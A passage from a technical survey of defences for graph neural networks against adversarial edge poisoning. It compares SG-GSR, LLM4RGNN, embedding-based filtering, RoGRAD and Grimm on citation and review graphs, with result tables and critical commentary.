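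Unlike the other systems covered so far, SG-GSR discards its edited graph after training and makes its predictions on the attacked graph, including all the adversarial edges. The network computes attention weights for that graph's edges and uses them to make its predictions. Clean edges that the filter removed can therefore contribute again, and the added edges play no direct part. A wrong addition can harm the predictions only by affecting what the network learns during training.

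The method depends on the network learning to recognise adversarial edges it did not train on. In and colleagues plotted the attention weights on Cora after Metattack. Most adversarial edges had weights close to zero, while clean edges tended to have larger ones, and the separation was clearer than in SuperGAT. Because each node can also give weight to itself, a node whose edges all look adversarial can rely on its own features.

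SG-GSR needs much less computation than Pro-GNN because it does much of its work in advance. On Cora, node2vec took 23 seconds and each SG-GSR training epoch took 0.057 seconds, compared with 0.035 for SuperGAT and 3.6 for Pro-GNN. On Pubmed, node2vec took less than four minutes, while Pro-GNN ran out of memory on the 12-gigabyte card that In and colleagues used.

### Nodes with few links

In most graphs, a few nodes have many edges and most have few. In and colleagues found that this imbalance was worse in the trusted subgraph than in the original. As a result, the edge-scoring loss mostly reflects edges at well-connected nodes, and the network learns less about how to judge edges at other nodes. Attacks also cause larger drops in accuracy at poorly connected nodes.

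SG-GSR handles this problem by changing the loss, whereas STABLE changes how much each neighbour counts. In the simplest version, SG-GSR calls a node low-degree if it has fewer edges than the median node and high-degree otherwise. It then sorts the edges of the training graph into three groups by whether they join two low-degree nodes, two high-degree nodes or one of each. It computes a loss for each group and adds up the results.

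This works because each group's loss is an average over its own edges. Suppose 900 edges join high-degree nodes and 100 join low-degree ones. In a single average over all 1,000 edges, the low-degree group would have a tenth of the influence. With two separate averages, the groups count equally, so each edge between low-degree nodes has nine times the influence of an edge between high-degree ones. The network still passes information along all the edges together, so the grouping affects only the training signal.

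The main experiments use three bands of degrees, which makes six groups. On Cora under Metattack at a rate of 25%, accuracy was 82.1% without grouping, 82.8% with three groups and 83.4% with six. Low-degree nodes, which grouping was designed to help, gained 2.5 points, from 78.2% to 80.7%. High-degree nodes gained 2.3 points, from 84.4% to 86.7%, so the gap between the two stayed almost the same. When the features were noisy as well, low-degree nodes gained 4.4 points and high-degree nodes gained 2.3.

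### Random additions are worse than none

In and colleagues added the parts of SG-GSR to SuperGAT one at a time. The table gives the accuracy on Cora as a percentage. In the last column, the graph has been attacked by Metattack and half of the nodes also have random noise in their features.

| Version | Clean | Metattack, 25% | Metattack and feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 84.3 | 62.6 | 56.5 |
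| With the trusted subgraph | 84.4 | 80.6 | 58.6 |
| With random additions | 83.6 | 78.0 | 49.9 |
| With additions by predicted class | 84.6 | 81.0 | 60.1 |
| With additions by class and features | 84.9 | 81.7 | 64.1 |
| With additions by class, features and proximity | 84.6 | 82.1 | 64.3 |
| With grouped training as well | 85.5 | 83.4 | 67.6 |

Random additions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points under Metattack and by 8.7 points when the features were noisy too, which left SG-GSR less accurate than an undefended SuperGAT. With both the attack and noisy features, the loss on Citeseer was 12.2 points. Most random pairs on these graphs join papers of different classes, as many of the attacker's edges do, so adding them does further damage instead of making up for the lost citations.

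Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, similarly found that adding training data can lower SG-GSR's accuracy, even when a trained model generates the data. They used generative models to create artificial labelled papers with links to the real ones, and merged these into an attacked Cora graph. SG-GSR's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 75.6% when the papers came from DoG, a generator that learns to reproduce all the links in the graph it receives, including adversarial ones. It rose to 79.1% with a generator designed to ignore unreliable edges.

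In the ablation, SG-GSR beats SuperGAT by 20.8 points under Metattack. The trusted subgraph accounts for 18 of those points, the added edges for 1.5 and grouped training for 1.3. On Citeseer, the added edges contribute only 0.3 points, but they contribute more when the features are noisy, adding 5.7 points on Cora.

Most of SG-GSR's protection against Metattack therefore comes from a filter that runs once and doesn't use the classifier. When the classifier's predictions alone decided which edges to add, accuracy on Cora rose by 0.4 points under Metattack, which is within the variation between runs. On Citeseer, it fell by 0.1 points, and by 1.9 with noisy features. Accuracy was higher when the predictions only ranked candidates that were already similar in features or position. But In and colleagues did not test the candidate lists without the ranking, so their results don't show whether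 updating the added edges in every epoch is any better than choosing them once from the lists. These updates are the only step in which SG-GSR alternates between training and editing.

To test the lists when the predictions are unreliable, In and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels with wrong ones. With 30% of the labels wrong, the full method scored 71.9% on Citeseer, compared with 69.3% for additions based on predicted class alone. On Cora, the difference was only half a point.

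### Results under attack

The main comparison covers SG-GSR and twelve other methods. This table gives the percentage accuracy on Cora for five of the thirteen, averaged over three runs. RSGNN uses node features to learn which nodes to link.

| Method | Clean | Metattack, 25% | Metattack and feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 85.4 | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| Pro-GNN | 82.9 | 70.7 | 47.7 |
| STABLE | 85.1 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
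| RSGNN | 85.1 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
| SG-GSR | 85.5 | 83.1 | 67.6 |

SG-GSR lost only 2.4 points under an attack that lowered SuperGAT's score by more than 22. (The ablation gives 83.4% for the same system, an unimportant difference.) Its lead over RSGNN is 1.3 points on both Cora and Citeseer. The largest lead was on Polblogs, where SG-GSR scored 87.8% and the next best method, SuperGAT, scored 79.6%. Most of the defences compared did worse on Polblogs than no defence, which again shows how much they depend on features. Against Nettack, with five changes per target on Cora, SG-GSR scored 77.1%, STABLE 76.3% and SuperGAT 60.6%.

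Adding feature noise to Metattack hurt every method badly. STABLE and Pro-GNN fell below SuperGAT, probably because both use word similarity to decide which edges to weaken, and the noise makes that similarity unreliable. SG-GSR did best on Cora but still lost 15.5 points to the noise. On Pubmed, its lead over RSGNN was only 0.3 points. The noise was random, so these results do not show what would happen if an attacker chose the features to deceive the filter.

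On Cora at a perturbation rate of 25%, Wang and colleagues report lower figures than In and colleagues for both systems, with 77.8% for SG-GSR and 69.6% for STABLE. Their figures for Pro-GNN (69.7%) and the GCN (47.5%) match those of Jin and colleagues. SG-GSR is still well ahead, but STABLE no longer has an advantage over Pro-GNN. On Polblogs, they obtained the same 87.8% for SG-GSR as In and colleagues, but 80.0% for STABLE instead of 75.2%. Differences in tuning may explain the lower results on Cora, since In and colleagues fitted their settings closely to each graph and attack. SG-GSR's lead over the older methods still looks dependable, but these results cast doubt on its near-complete recovery on Cora.

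### Simulated review fraud

In and colleagues also built two graphs from Amazon reviews to imitate fraud in an online shop. The nodes are products from the garden and pet departments, and a link between two products means the same user reviewed both. The features record the words in a product's reviews, and the task is to predict the product's category. They then simulated 100 fraudsters, who each reviewed 100 randomly chosen garden products or 200 pet products, using text copied from existing reviews. The fake reviews create false links and put misleading words into the features.

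| Method | Garden, clean | Garden, fraud | Pet, clean | Pet, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 86.0 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 80.6 |
| STABLE | 84.3 | 81.0 | 87.9 | 80.8 |
| ElasticGNN | 88.4 | 82.9 | 88.9 | 81.3 |
| SG-GSR | 88.3 | 83.3 | 89.4 | 81.9 |

SG-GSR came first on both graphs after the fraud, but by only 0.4 and 0.6 points over ElasticGNN. Its lead over SuperGAT, the undefended network, was 1.5 points on Garden and 1.3 on Pet, down from 2.3 and 2.1 on the clean graphs. SG-GSR therefore lost slightly more accuracy to the fraud than SuperGAT did, and finished ahead because it was more accurate on the clean graphs.

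The simulated fraudsters chose products at random and did not try to mislead a classifier, so their false links did less damage than Metattack's. An undefended SuperGAT lost 4 to 7 points under this attack, compared with more than 22 on Cora under Metattack. The copied reviews also made the features less useful for telling genuine links from false ones. SG-GSR made its large gains on Cora, where the attack was severe and the features were intact.

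## LLM4RGNN: a language model as judge of edges

SG-GSR compares the words in two papers, but papers on the same problem may use different words, and unrelated papers may share common ones. A large language model can instead read both abstracts and rate how closely the papers are related. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability in LLM4RGNN, a defence for graphs whose nodes carry text. LLM4RGNN edits the graph once, and any graph neural network can then be trained on the result. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) calls this approach pre-processing and puts GCN-Jaccard in the same group.

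Zhang and colleagues first tested whether better node features alone would protect a graph neural network well enough. When Metattack changed 20% of the edges in Cora and Pubmed, a GCN with ordinary word features lost 35.5% of its accuracy on average. Networks with features from language models still lost 23.1%. Both losses were large, so the false edges themselves had to be addressed.

### From GPT-4's ratings to a smaller model

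The training examples come from TAPE-Arxiv23, a citation graph of 46,198 recent computer science papers. Zhang and colleagues treated its citations as genuine and attacked the graph with Metattack, Nettack and MinMax. They used the edges that the attacks added as bad examples, and the deleted edges, together with a sample of untouched ones, as good examples.

For each example, GPT-4 received the titles and abstracts of the two papers. It had to write an analysis of about 100 words and rate how relevant the papers were to each other, from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 6 (directly relevant). It gave a 1 to a paper on energy use in buildings paired with one on hiding sound files in images, and a 6 to two papers on unsupervised machine translation.

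GPT-4 sometimes rated edges wrongly, but Zhang and colleagues knew where each edge came from, so they could filter out the wrong ratings. They kept a bad example only if GPT-4 had rated it 1, 2 or 3, and a good example only if it had rated it 4, 5 or 6. They also tried telling GPT-4 the right answer in advance and asking for an analysis to match. With 7,500 examples, a model trained on those analyses left 165 adversarial edges in an attacked Cora graph, compared with 114 for a model trained on the filtered analyses. They suggest that GPT-4 may have drawn on the answer while writing its analysis, which the smaller model can't do because it isn't given the answer.

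As a side effect, the filter discards false edges between related papers and genuine citations between unrelated ones, the cases where relevance is a poor guide to whether an edge is false. The smaller model therefore learns to recognise relevance, so it can detect an attack only to the extent that the attacker links unrelated papers.

The finished dataset contains 26,518 rated edges and cost $247 to produce. Zhang and colleagues used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to write the same kind of analysis and rating. Fine-tuning took less than nine hours, and the tuned model needs 15 gigabytes of memory to run. A version tuned on 5,000 examples, which cost $47 to produce, already beat the earlier defences.

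### Rating existing edges and finding missing ones

Zhang and colleagues justify the smaller model by the cost of GPT-4. They estimate that having GPT-4 rate every pair of nodes in Pubmed would cost $9.72 million. This looks high, since they paid just under one cent per rated edge. At that rate, Pubmed's 194 million pairs would cost about $1.8 million, which is still far too much. But rating every pair is only necessary for finding missing edges. After a 20% attack, Pubmed has about 53,000 edges, which GPT-4 could rate for around $500.

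The smaller model makes it cheap to check existing edges on one graph after another, but it can't search all the pairs either. It takes 0.64 seconds per edge on Pubmed, so rating every pair in sequence would take about four years. LLM4RGNN leaves that search to a third and much lighter model. On an attacked graph, the whole procedure is:

1. Rate every existing edge from 1 to 6 with the tuned language model.
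2. Delete the edges whose rating is at or below a threshold $\beta$.
3. Convert each node's text into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a small language model.
4. Train a small neural network on the edges rated in step 1. Its input is the two nodes' vectors joined end to end, and its target is 1 for a rating of 5 or 6 and 0 for a lower one.
5. Apply this network to the unlinked pairs and add the most promising ones.

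If step 1 produces too few low ratings to learn from, the 4,000 pairs of nodes with the least similar vectors serve as additional negative examples. Training the predictor takes less than three minutes.

Let $p_{ij}$ be the predictor's output for nodes $i$ and $j$, and $A'$ the attacked adjacency matrix. The edges added for node $i$ are

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\{(i,j):\ A'_{ij}=0,\ \ p_{ij}>\gamma,\ \ p_{ij}\ \text{is among the } K \text{ highest for } i\}.$$

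If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and $K$ is 3, a paper whose best candidates score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 gains edges to the first three, while a paper whose best candidate scores 0.94 gains none. $K$ limits only the edges added from a paper's own candidate list, so either paper can gain more edges from other papers' lists.

Zhang and colleagues chose $\gamma$ between 0.91 and 0.99 and $K$ between 1 and 9, using accuracy on the validation nodes. For $\beta$ they tried 2, 3 and 4. Under Metattack at a perturbation rate of 20%, the best value was 4, which deletes every edge rated below 5. For the full Arxiv citation graph, which has 169,343 papers, they limited the search in step 5 to each paper's 2,000 most similar papers. The repair took about seven hours.

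### Accuracy under attack

The next table compares LLM4RGNN with three other defences after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. Arxiv and Products are samples of larger graphs, and Products is made up of products that people buy together. LLM4RGNN, Pro-GNN and STABLE each prepared a graph for a GCN. HANG-quad instead changes how the network passes information and leaves the graph as it is. Pro-GNN did not finish within 15 days on the three largest graphs in the table.

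| Graph | Pro-GNN | STABLE | HANG-quad | LLM4RGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 81.4 |
| Citeseer | 68.4 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Pubmed | – | 72.5 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| Arxiv | – | 58.2 | 41.6 | 69.2 |
| Products | – | 72.2 | 62.2 | 76.6 |

The attack alone had cut the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 84.3% to 57.4%, so LLM4RGNN recovered nearly all of the loss. Its lead is largest on Arxiv, whose papers most resemble those used for tuning. On Pubmed it only matched HANG-quad, which uses no language model. Classifying Pubmed papers by their words alone did almost as well in the experiments of Jin and colleagues, so an elaborate repair may add little accuracy on that dataset.

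Using a language model does not guarantee a good repair. GraphEdit, which also uses one to find noisy and missing edges, scored 73.8% on Cora under the same attack. It was designed to improve ordinary graphs, not to resist attacks.

LLM4RGNN helped other networks about as much as it helped the GCN. This table gives accuracy on Cora before and after the repair. In the Nettack test, the attacker changed five edges for each target. DICE, which was not used in the tuning, randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them.

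| Attack | GCN | GAT | RGCN | SimPGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, 5 changes | 55.1 → 84.1 | 60.0 → 83.0 | 60.3 → 85.1 | 52.6 → 83.6 |
| DICE, 40% | 71.6 → 79.5 | 71.8 → 79.1 | 72.8 → 79.9 | 74.4 → 79.6 |

After the repair, the four networks differ by about two points under Nettack and less than one under DICE. They had differed mainly in their sensitivity to false edges, and few false edges remained.

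The quality of the judge also matters. Metattack added 1,053 edges to Cora at a perturbation rate of 20%. GPT-3.5, used directly, failed to remove 186 of them, GPT-4 missed 90, and the tuned Mistral-7B missed 102. Tuning brought a small model close to GPT-4 on this task. All of these models are old as of late 2026, and a current one would probably miss fewer.

### Removing edges against adding them

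Zhang and colleagues also trained the GCN on graphs from which LLM4RGNN had removed edges but added none. The table compares this variant with the full method under Metattack.

| Perturbation rate | Cora, removal only | Cora, full | Citeseer, removal only | Citeseer, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.8 | 84.1 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| 5% | 80.5 | 81.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| 10% | 79.8 | 81.8 | 71.5 | 73.6 |
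| 20% | 78.7 | 81.4 | 71.1 | 74.1 |

On Cora at a 20% attack rate, removing edges accounts for 21 of the 24 points gained over the undefended GCN. Most of SG-GSR's protection likewise comes from its initial filter. Adding edges helps LLM4RGNN more than it helps SG-GSR, and the benefit grows with the strength of the attack, from 0.3 points on the clean Cora graph to 2.7 at the highest rate. One likely reason is that the judge misses more false edges when the attack adds more, and new neighbours of the right class dilute them, as Li and colleagues suggested for STABLE.

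Without an attack, the repair brought no benefit on Cora. The GCN scored 84.3% on the untouched graph, 83.8% after removals alone and 84.1% after both steps.

### More accurate than the original graph

In several experiments, a network did better when trained on a repaired graph than on the graph before the attack. The clearest case is the full Arxiv graph, where GAT scored 65.0% on the original graph, 52.0% after DICE changed 40% of the edges, and 66.8% after LLM4RGNN repaired the attacked graph. This did not happen on Cora, where the GCN scored 79.5% after the repair of a 40% attack, almost five points below its score on the clean graph.

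A repair that only restored the original graph could not beat it, apart from chance variation. LLM4RGNN must therefore be improving the graph for classification, and the number of edges it adds points the same way. These figures are for Metattack at 20%:

| Graph | Original edges | Adversarial edges removed | Edges added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5,429 | 90% | 9,878 |
| Citeseer | 4,225 | 89% | 7,215 |
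| Pubmed | 44,338 | 57% | 97,057 |
| Arxiv | 33,520 | 96% | 52,621 |
| Products | 29,676 | 70% | 46,827 |

On every graph, LLM4RGNN adds more edges than the graph originally had. Under Metattack, hardly any of the edges added to Cora can be restored citations, because the attack deletes so few there. DICE deleted many more, roughly 1,100 of Cora's edges at a rate of 40%, and LLM4RGNN then added 8,495. Even if those included every deleted citation, about seven in eight would be links that never existed.

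LLM4RGNN sometimes produced a better graph from attacked data than from clean data. On the Arxiv sample, the GCN scored 68.2% on the repaired clean graph and 69.2% on the repaired version of the graph that Metattack had damaged most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's edges help train the predictor, because the language model gives them low ratings and they then serve as negative examples, which a clean graph has few of.

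The choice of threshold may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues seem to have restricted $\beta$ to 1 or 2 for clean graphs, to avoid deleting too many edges. For attacked graphs they could use a threshold of 4, which would remove many more genuine edges between loosely related papers, and this may itself raise accuracy. The restriction also assumes that the defender knows whether the graph has been attacked. Repairing clean and attacked graphs with the same set of allowed thresholds would show how much of the effect remains.

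An investigator looking for forged edges could ignore the links LLM4RGNN adds and use only its list of deletions, each of which comes with a written reason. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how many genuine edges LLM4RGNN deleted, so their results do not show how reliable that list is. On Pubmed, the list would also miss more than four in ten forged edges. All of Pubmed's papers are about diabetes, so the judge probably rates many pairs from different classes as relevant to each other.

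### What the judge depends on

LLM4RGNN avoids the circularity of alternating repair. The language model sees only the two texts in a pair, so changing other edges cannot alter its rating. The predictor learns from those ratings rather than from the classes that a poisoned classifier predicts. The classifier affects the repair only through the validation accuracy used to choose $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $K$. However, the language model never learns from the task, so if the classes divide papers in a way that relevance doesn't capture, as on Pubmed, no later round corrects the mismatch.

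The method also needs text, so it cannot run on Polblogs, which has none. Zhang and colleagues leave graphs without text to future work. Moderate damage to the text seems to have little effect on accuracy. When they replaced a random 10% to 40% of the text in Cora and Citeseer, accuracy changed by less than two points. This test doesn't show what deliberately misleading text would do.

The language models' training data may also include the benchmark papers, since those in Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed were public long before the models were trained. A model trained on a paper's reference list might identify a genuine citation from memorised text, which would make the defence look better than it would on private or recent data. TAPE-Arxiv23 contains only papers from 2023 or later, but Zhang and colleagues used it for tuning, so it is not an independent test of LLM4RGNN.

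Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, studied a related form of leakage in networks whose node features come from language models. The advantage of these features over simple word features shrank on TAPE-Arxiv23, as it would if the models had memorised the older benchmarks. They then fine-tuned E5-Large on training sets that included between 0% and 100% of the test data. More overlap raised accuracy, but the share of accuracy lost to an attack stayed about the same, so they concluded that leakage does not explain most of the robustness. However, their experiment leaked class labels, whereas LLM4RGNN could benefit from remembering which papers cite which. That memory would help it most in judging edges, and neither team tested for it.

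### Filtering edges by embeddings

Ma and colleagues also propose a much simpler way to clean a graph with a language model. The model converts each node's text into a vector, called an embedding. The defence then computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two nodes on each edge and deletes edges whose similarity is below a threshold. This is GCN-Jaccard with embeddings in place of shared words. It needs one run of the model per node instead of one per edge, and no ratings from GPT-4. Producing embeddings for Pubmed with a seven-billion-parameter model took about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

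The table shows a GCN's accuracy with embeddings from TAPE. In TAPE, GPT-3.5 writes an explanation of each paper, and a smaller model, fine-tuned for the dataset, converts the paper and the explanation into a vector.

| Graph | Clean | Metattack, 20% | Filtered | DICE, 40% | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| Pubmed | 93.1 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 85.7 | 94.2 |
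| Products | 85.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| TAPE-Arxiv23 | 74.5 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 | 74.7 |

Under Metattack, filtering raised accuracy above the clean level on three of the four graphs but barely helped on Cora, where the gain with E5-Large embeddings was one point. The gain on TAPE-Arxiv23 is the most reassuring because the models' training data is unlikely to include those papers.

On Pubmed, 92% of the papers whose TAPE embeddings are closest to a given paper's belong to the same class as that paper, compared with 76% for simple word features. A similarity threshold on TAPE embeddings therefore works much like comparing predicted classes. It removes links between classes whether they were added by an attacker or are real citations, which explains how a GNN can be more accurate on a filtered graph than on the clean one.

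This raises Zheng and colleagues' objection that the editing may be unnecessary, and Ma and colleagues' results with GraphSAGE support it. GraphSAGE is a network that keeps a node's own description separate from the average of its neighbours. With TAPE embeddings and no filtering, it scored 94.1% on the Pubmed graph that Metattack had poisoned, within 0.1 points of the filtered GCN. It was slightly ahead of the filtered GCN on Cora and behind by 0.4 and 1.2 points on the other two graphs. A network that relies more on each node's own text can therefore achieve much of what the filter does for a GCN.

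The result also depends on the threshold. Ma and colleagues note that graphs with more homophily usually need a lower threshold, but a defender with only the poisoned graph can't measure the original homophily directly. Their comparison with older defences is of little use in judging the filter. On Cora, under DICE at a nominal attack rate of 40%, SimPGCN scored 40.4% in their tests and 74.4% in those of Zhang and colleagues.

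If a defence relies on text, an attacker can change the text too. Ma and colleagues combined Metattack with automatic rewriting of whole sentences in the training papers. On Pubmed, this lowered the accuracy of a GCN with E5-Large embeddings from 84.7% to 77.1%. With TAPE on Cora, the rewriting made no real difference. They did not test the filter against the combined attack, so it is unclear how well it could still identify false edges using embeddings of altered text.

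### Refining text and edges in rounds

LLM4RGNN and the embedding filter both query a language model once. Wang, Kharel and Gao (2025), in *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?*, argue that a single pass leaves poor output uncorrected. Their system, RoGRAD, uses a language model to write artificial papers that fill the gaps in graphs that have lost edges, labels, features or nodes. Papers written in one attempt tend to sound alike. For example, abstracts on neural networks and reinforcement learning may follow nearly the same template, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

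RoGRAD therefore revises each artificial paper. In every round, it retrieves the ten most similar real papers of the intended class and checks that the draft is close enough to its own class, far enough from other classes, not a near copy of a real paper, and not a near copy of an earlier draft. Each failed check becomes an instruction for the next draft, such as to remove terms that belong to another class. Revision stops when the draft passes all four checks or the rounds reach a limit. RoGRAD then adds the paper to the graph with its intended class as a pseudo-label and links it to every real paper whose similarity exceeds 0.7.

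A second loop edits real papers and edges while a network learns node descriptions. Every five epochs, RoGRAD picks 15 papers and retrieves the neighbours closest to each in the network's current descriptions. The language model rewrites the chosen papers to make their classes more distinct and decides whether each retrieved pair should be linked. The network then continues training on the result. This comes close to alternating repair, since the network's current state determines which pairs the language model examines. The scale is small, at about 1,500 pairs with ten neighbours per paper and 50 epochs.

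Before building RoGRAD, Wang and colleagues tested when language models help. They damaged Cora by removing nodes, features, training labels and links between papers of the same class, alone and in combination. The table gives accuracy by total damage, which is the sum of the fractions removed, so losing half the nodes and half the features counts as 1.0. ACM-GNN uses no language model. LLM4NG adds artificial papers that a language model writes in one attempt, and the last column shows a GCN that uses embeddings from Mistral-7B.

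| Total damage | GCN | ACM-GNN | TAPE | LLM4NG | Mistral embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| 0.5 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 81.7 | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| 1.0 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 80.6 | 83.9 |
| 1.8 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 59.1 | 62.2 | 76.0 |

When the damage was small, text written by a language model brought no clear benefit, and TAPE did worse than a plain GCN. Once most of the ordinary information was gone, the same methods led by more than ten points. Embeddings helped at lower levels of damage, and by much more. This pattern would make sense if a language model mainly supplies outside knowledge, which adds little while the graph and its text are still good enough.

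Wang and colleagues call their removals attacks, but these tests only removed information and never added misleading edges, so they don't show whether consulting the language model repeatedly would find forged edges better than LLM4RGNN's single pass. Revising the artificial papers improved accuracy by more than 10% on heavily damaged Cora graphs, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of repeated rewriting from the effect of showing the model real examples.

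RoGRAD's own figures should also be read with caution. It searches for papers of the same class across the whole graph, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how it treats papers whose class is supposed to be unknown. Any use of the true test labels would inflate the accuracy. On Cora, with one kind of damage at a time, RoGRAD averaged 85.7%, compared with 85.1% for the Mistral embeddings, which do not require writing or revising any papers. In the worst cases the embeddings did better, at 81.7% against 80.9%.

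## Grimm: detecting and correcting edges during a training run

Grimm records how each node's description changes from epoch to epoch and looks for nodes whose descriptions change in unusual ways, whereas the defences described so far judge an edge by the words, descriptions or predictions at its two ends. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GRIMM*, designed it as an add-on that edits the graph while a network trains, without changing the network's design. They argue that other defences force users to give up the network they chose. That is true of STABLE, which uses a modified GCN, but not of one-pass cleaning, which produces a graph that any network can train on.

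### Feature trajectories

Let $z_i^{(t)}$ be the description of node $i$ that a chosen layer of the network produces at epoch $t$. The node's feature trajectory is the sequence

$$\mathcal{T}_i=[z_i^{(0)},\,z_i^{(1)},\,z_i^{(2)},\ldots].$$

Grimm also needs a trajectory for each edge, which is harder to obtain because a network outputs only the combined messages of all a node's neighbours. For a GCN, Grimm estimates how much the edge between $i$ and $j$ contributed to node $i$'s movement in one epoch:

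$$\Delta_{i,(i,j)}^{(t)}=\Big(L_{ij}\,Z^{(t)}\big(W^{(t+1)}-W^{(t)}\big)\Big)_i.$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix with only this link kept, $Z^{(t)}$ holds the descriptions from the layer below, and $W$ holds the layer's weights. A node's movement is the sum of its edges' contributions. For example, if a paper's single feature rises by 0.10 in an epoch, three genuine citations might contribute 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, and an adversarial edge −0.05. The formula is approximate because it leaves out the activation function and any change in the descriptions from the layer below.

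### Why a poisoned node should stand out

Liu and colleagues attacked Cora with Metattack, trained a four-layer GCN on the result, reduced each node's hidden representation to a single number, and plotted it over time. They labelled misclassified nodes "attacked" and correctly classified nodes "non-attacked", and the two groups followed visibly different paths. But a GCN also misclassifies about one in six nodes on clean Cora, so the difference may reflect misclassification in general rather than the attack.

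They also offer a proof that the two kinds of trajectory are distinguishable at every layer. It supposes that an attacked node first moves towards its true class, while the false messages have little effect, then turns and ends up in the wrong class. If the detour lasts $q$ of $n$ epochs, the proof puts the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of trajectory differences at no less than

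$$\frac{6q^4}{n(1-C^2)},$$

where $C$ measures how straight normal trajectories are and is close to 1 for a network that learns well. With 200 epochs, a detour of 40 and $C=0.9$, the bound exceeds 400,000, which would make detection practically perfect.

The proof's weak point is that it assumes the detour and estimates its length at 10% to 30% of the epochs, without deriving either from how an attack works. Zügner and Günnemann concluded that Metattack sends training in the wrong direction from the start, which leaves less room for an initial move in the right direction.

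The detour matters because Grimm discards each trajectory's destination. To make trajectories from different graphs comparable, it shifts them all to start at the same point, rotates them to end in the same direction, and rescales them. A node that headed straight for the wrong class from the first epoch would then look much like one that headed straight for the right class.

### Building detectors from normal trajectories

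A defender has no labelled examples of poisoned trajectories. Grimm gets around this with negative selection, a method modelled on the immune system, which produces many kinds of immune cell and eliminates those that react to the body's own tissue. The remaining cells react to foreign material. Grimm's version has five steps:

1. Collect trajectories from a part of the graph that is known to be clean.
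2. Shift, rotate and rescale them.
3. Train a small generator network that proposes the next step of a trajectory from the last one, and run it repeatedly to produce many possible trajectories.
4. Discard every generated trajectory whose mean squared difference from a clean one is below a threshold $\rho$. The rest are the detectors.
5. Flag a node if its trajectory's average mean squared difference from the detectors is at most $\rho$.

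The first step is demanding for the defender because it requires a region of the graph that the attacker has not altered. In the experiments, Liu and colleagues set aside a random tenth of each graph and prevented the attacker from changing it. Where no such region exists, Grimm trains a copy of the network on a different, trusted graph and uses the trajectories from that copy.

The third step relies on a claimed minimum for how closely a node's successive movements agree. As stated, the minimum can't hold for every node, because even the slowest node would have to move at a speed comparable to the fastest one's. For GAT and GraphSAGE, Liu and colleagues simply chose a constant for the minimum. The generator is therefore better seen as a heuristic than as a way to list every possible trajectory.

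Negative selection has also performed poorly on data with many dimensions. Each detector covers the points within a certain distance of it, and Stibor, Timmis and Eckert show in *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems* that the volume covered becomes tiny in high dimensions. A ball of radius 1 has a volume of 3.14 in two dimensions and about 0.0000000014 in 41. They use this to explain why negative selection had earlier caught only 1% to 2% of the anomalies in a 41-dimensional dataset. Following just two features for 286 epochs produces a trajectory of 572 numbers. The comparison isn't exact, since real trajectories are fairly smooth and Grimm's averaged threshold allows larger distances as trajectories lengthen. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy changed little over a wide range of $\rho$.

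A simpler design would skip the generator and measure how far each trajectory lies from the clean ones. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) does this for images. Its method, BaDLoss, looks for training images that an attacker has altered to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the trained model give a label the attacker chose. BaDLoss records the loss on every image for 30 epochs and compares each record with the 50 most similar records from 250 images known to be clean. It then discards the 40% of images whose records differ most and trains a new model on the rest.

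On the CIFAR-10 image collection, with seven attacks present at once, the backdoors worked 8.0% of the time after BaDLoss and 64.5% on average after other defences. Training dynamics can therefore expose poisoned data, but BaDLoss also discarded many clean images. Only about 8% of the images were poisoned, and at least four in five of those it discarded were clean. The model learned some kinds of poisoned image faster than clean ones and others more slowly, so poisoned data may not have one characteristic learning curve.

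Using only clean examples may be a handicap. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, found that negative selection needed examples of both normal and abnormal data to be accurate. A defender can create abnormal examples by attacking clean graphs. *Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks* (2019) runs Metattack on clean graphs from similar fields, trains a network to penalise the edges that the attack added, and transfers this ability to the poisoned graph.

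### From a flagged node to an edited graph

Grimm acts at checkpoints a fixed number of epochs apart and only records trajectories in between. At each checkpoint it builds new detectors, tests the nodes, and examines the edges of every node it flags. Two rules decide what happens next:

- If an edge of the node also has an abnormal trajectory, Grimm deletes it.
- If all the node's edges look normal, Grimm infers that the attacker deleted one, and tries out missing edges until it finds one to restore.

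The second rule is much less reliable, since a trajectory can be abnormal for reasons other than a missing edge. Each node in Cora's largest component has about 2,500 possible partners, and Liu and colleagues do not describe a way to narrow them down. They also contradict themselves about how to recognise the right partner. In one clause they end the search at a normal trajectory, but in the next they identify the deleted edge by an abnormal one.

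Grimm can therefore add edges that were never in the original graph, which Liu and colleagues call auxiliary edges. They consider such an edge nearly harmless if the two nodes it connects already shared a neighbour. On clean graphs, Grimm adds auxiliary edges deliberately to improve accuracy.

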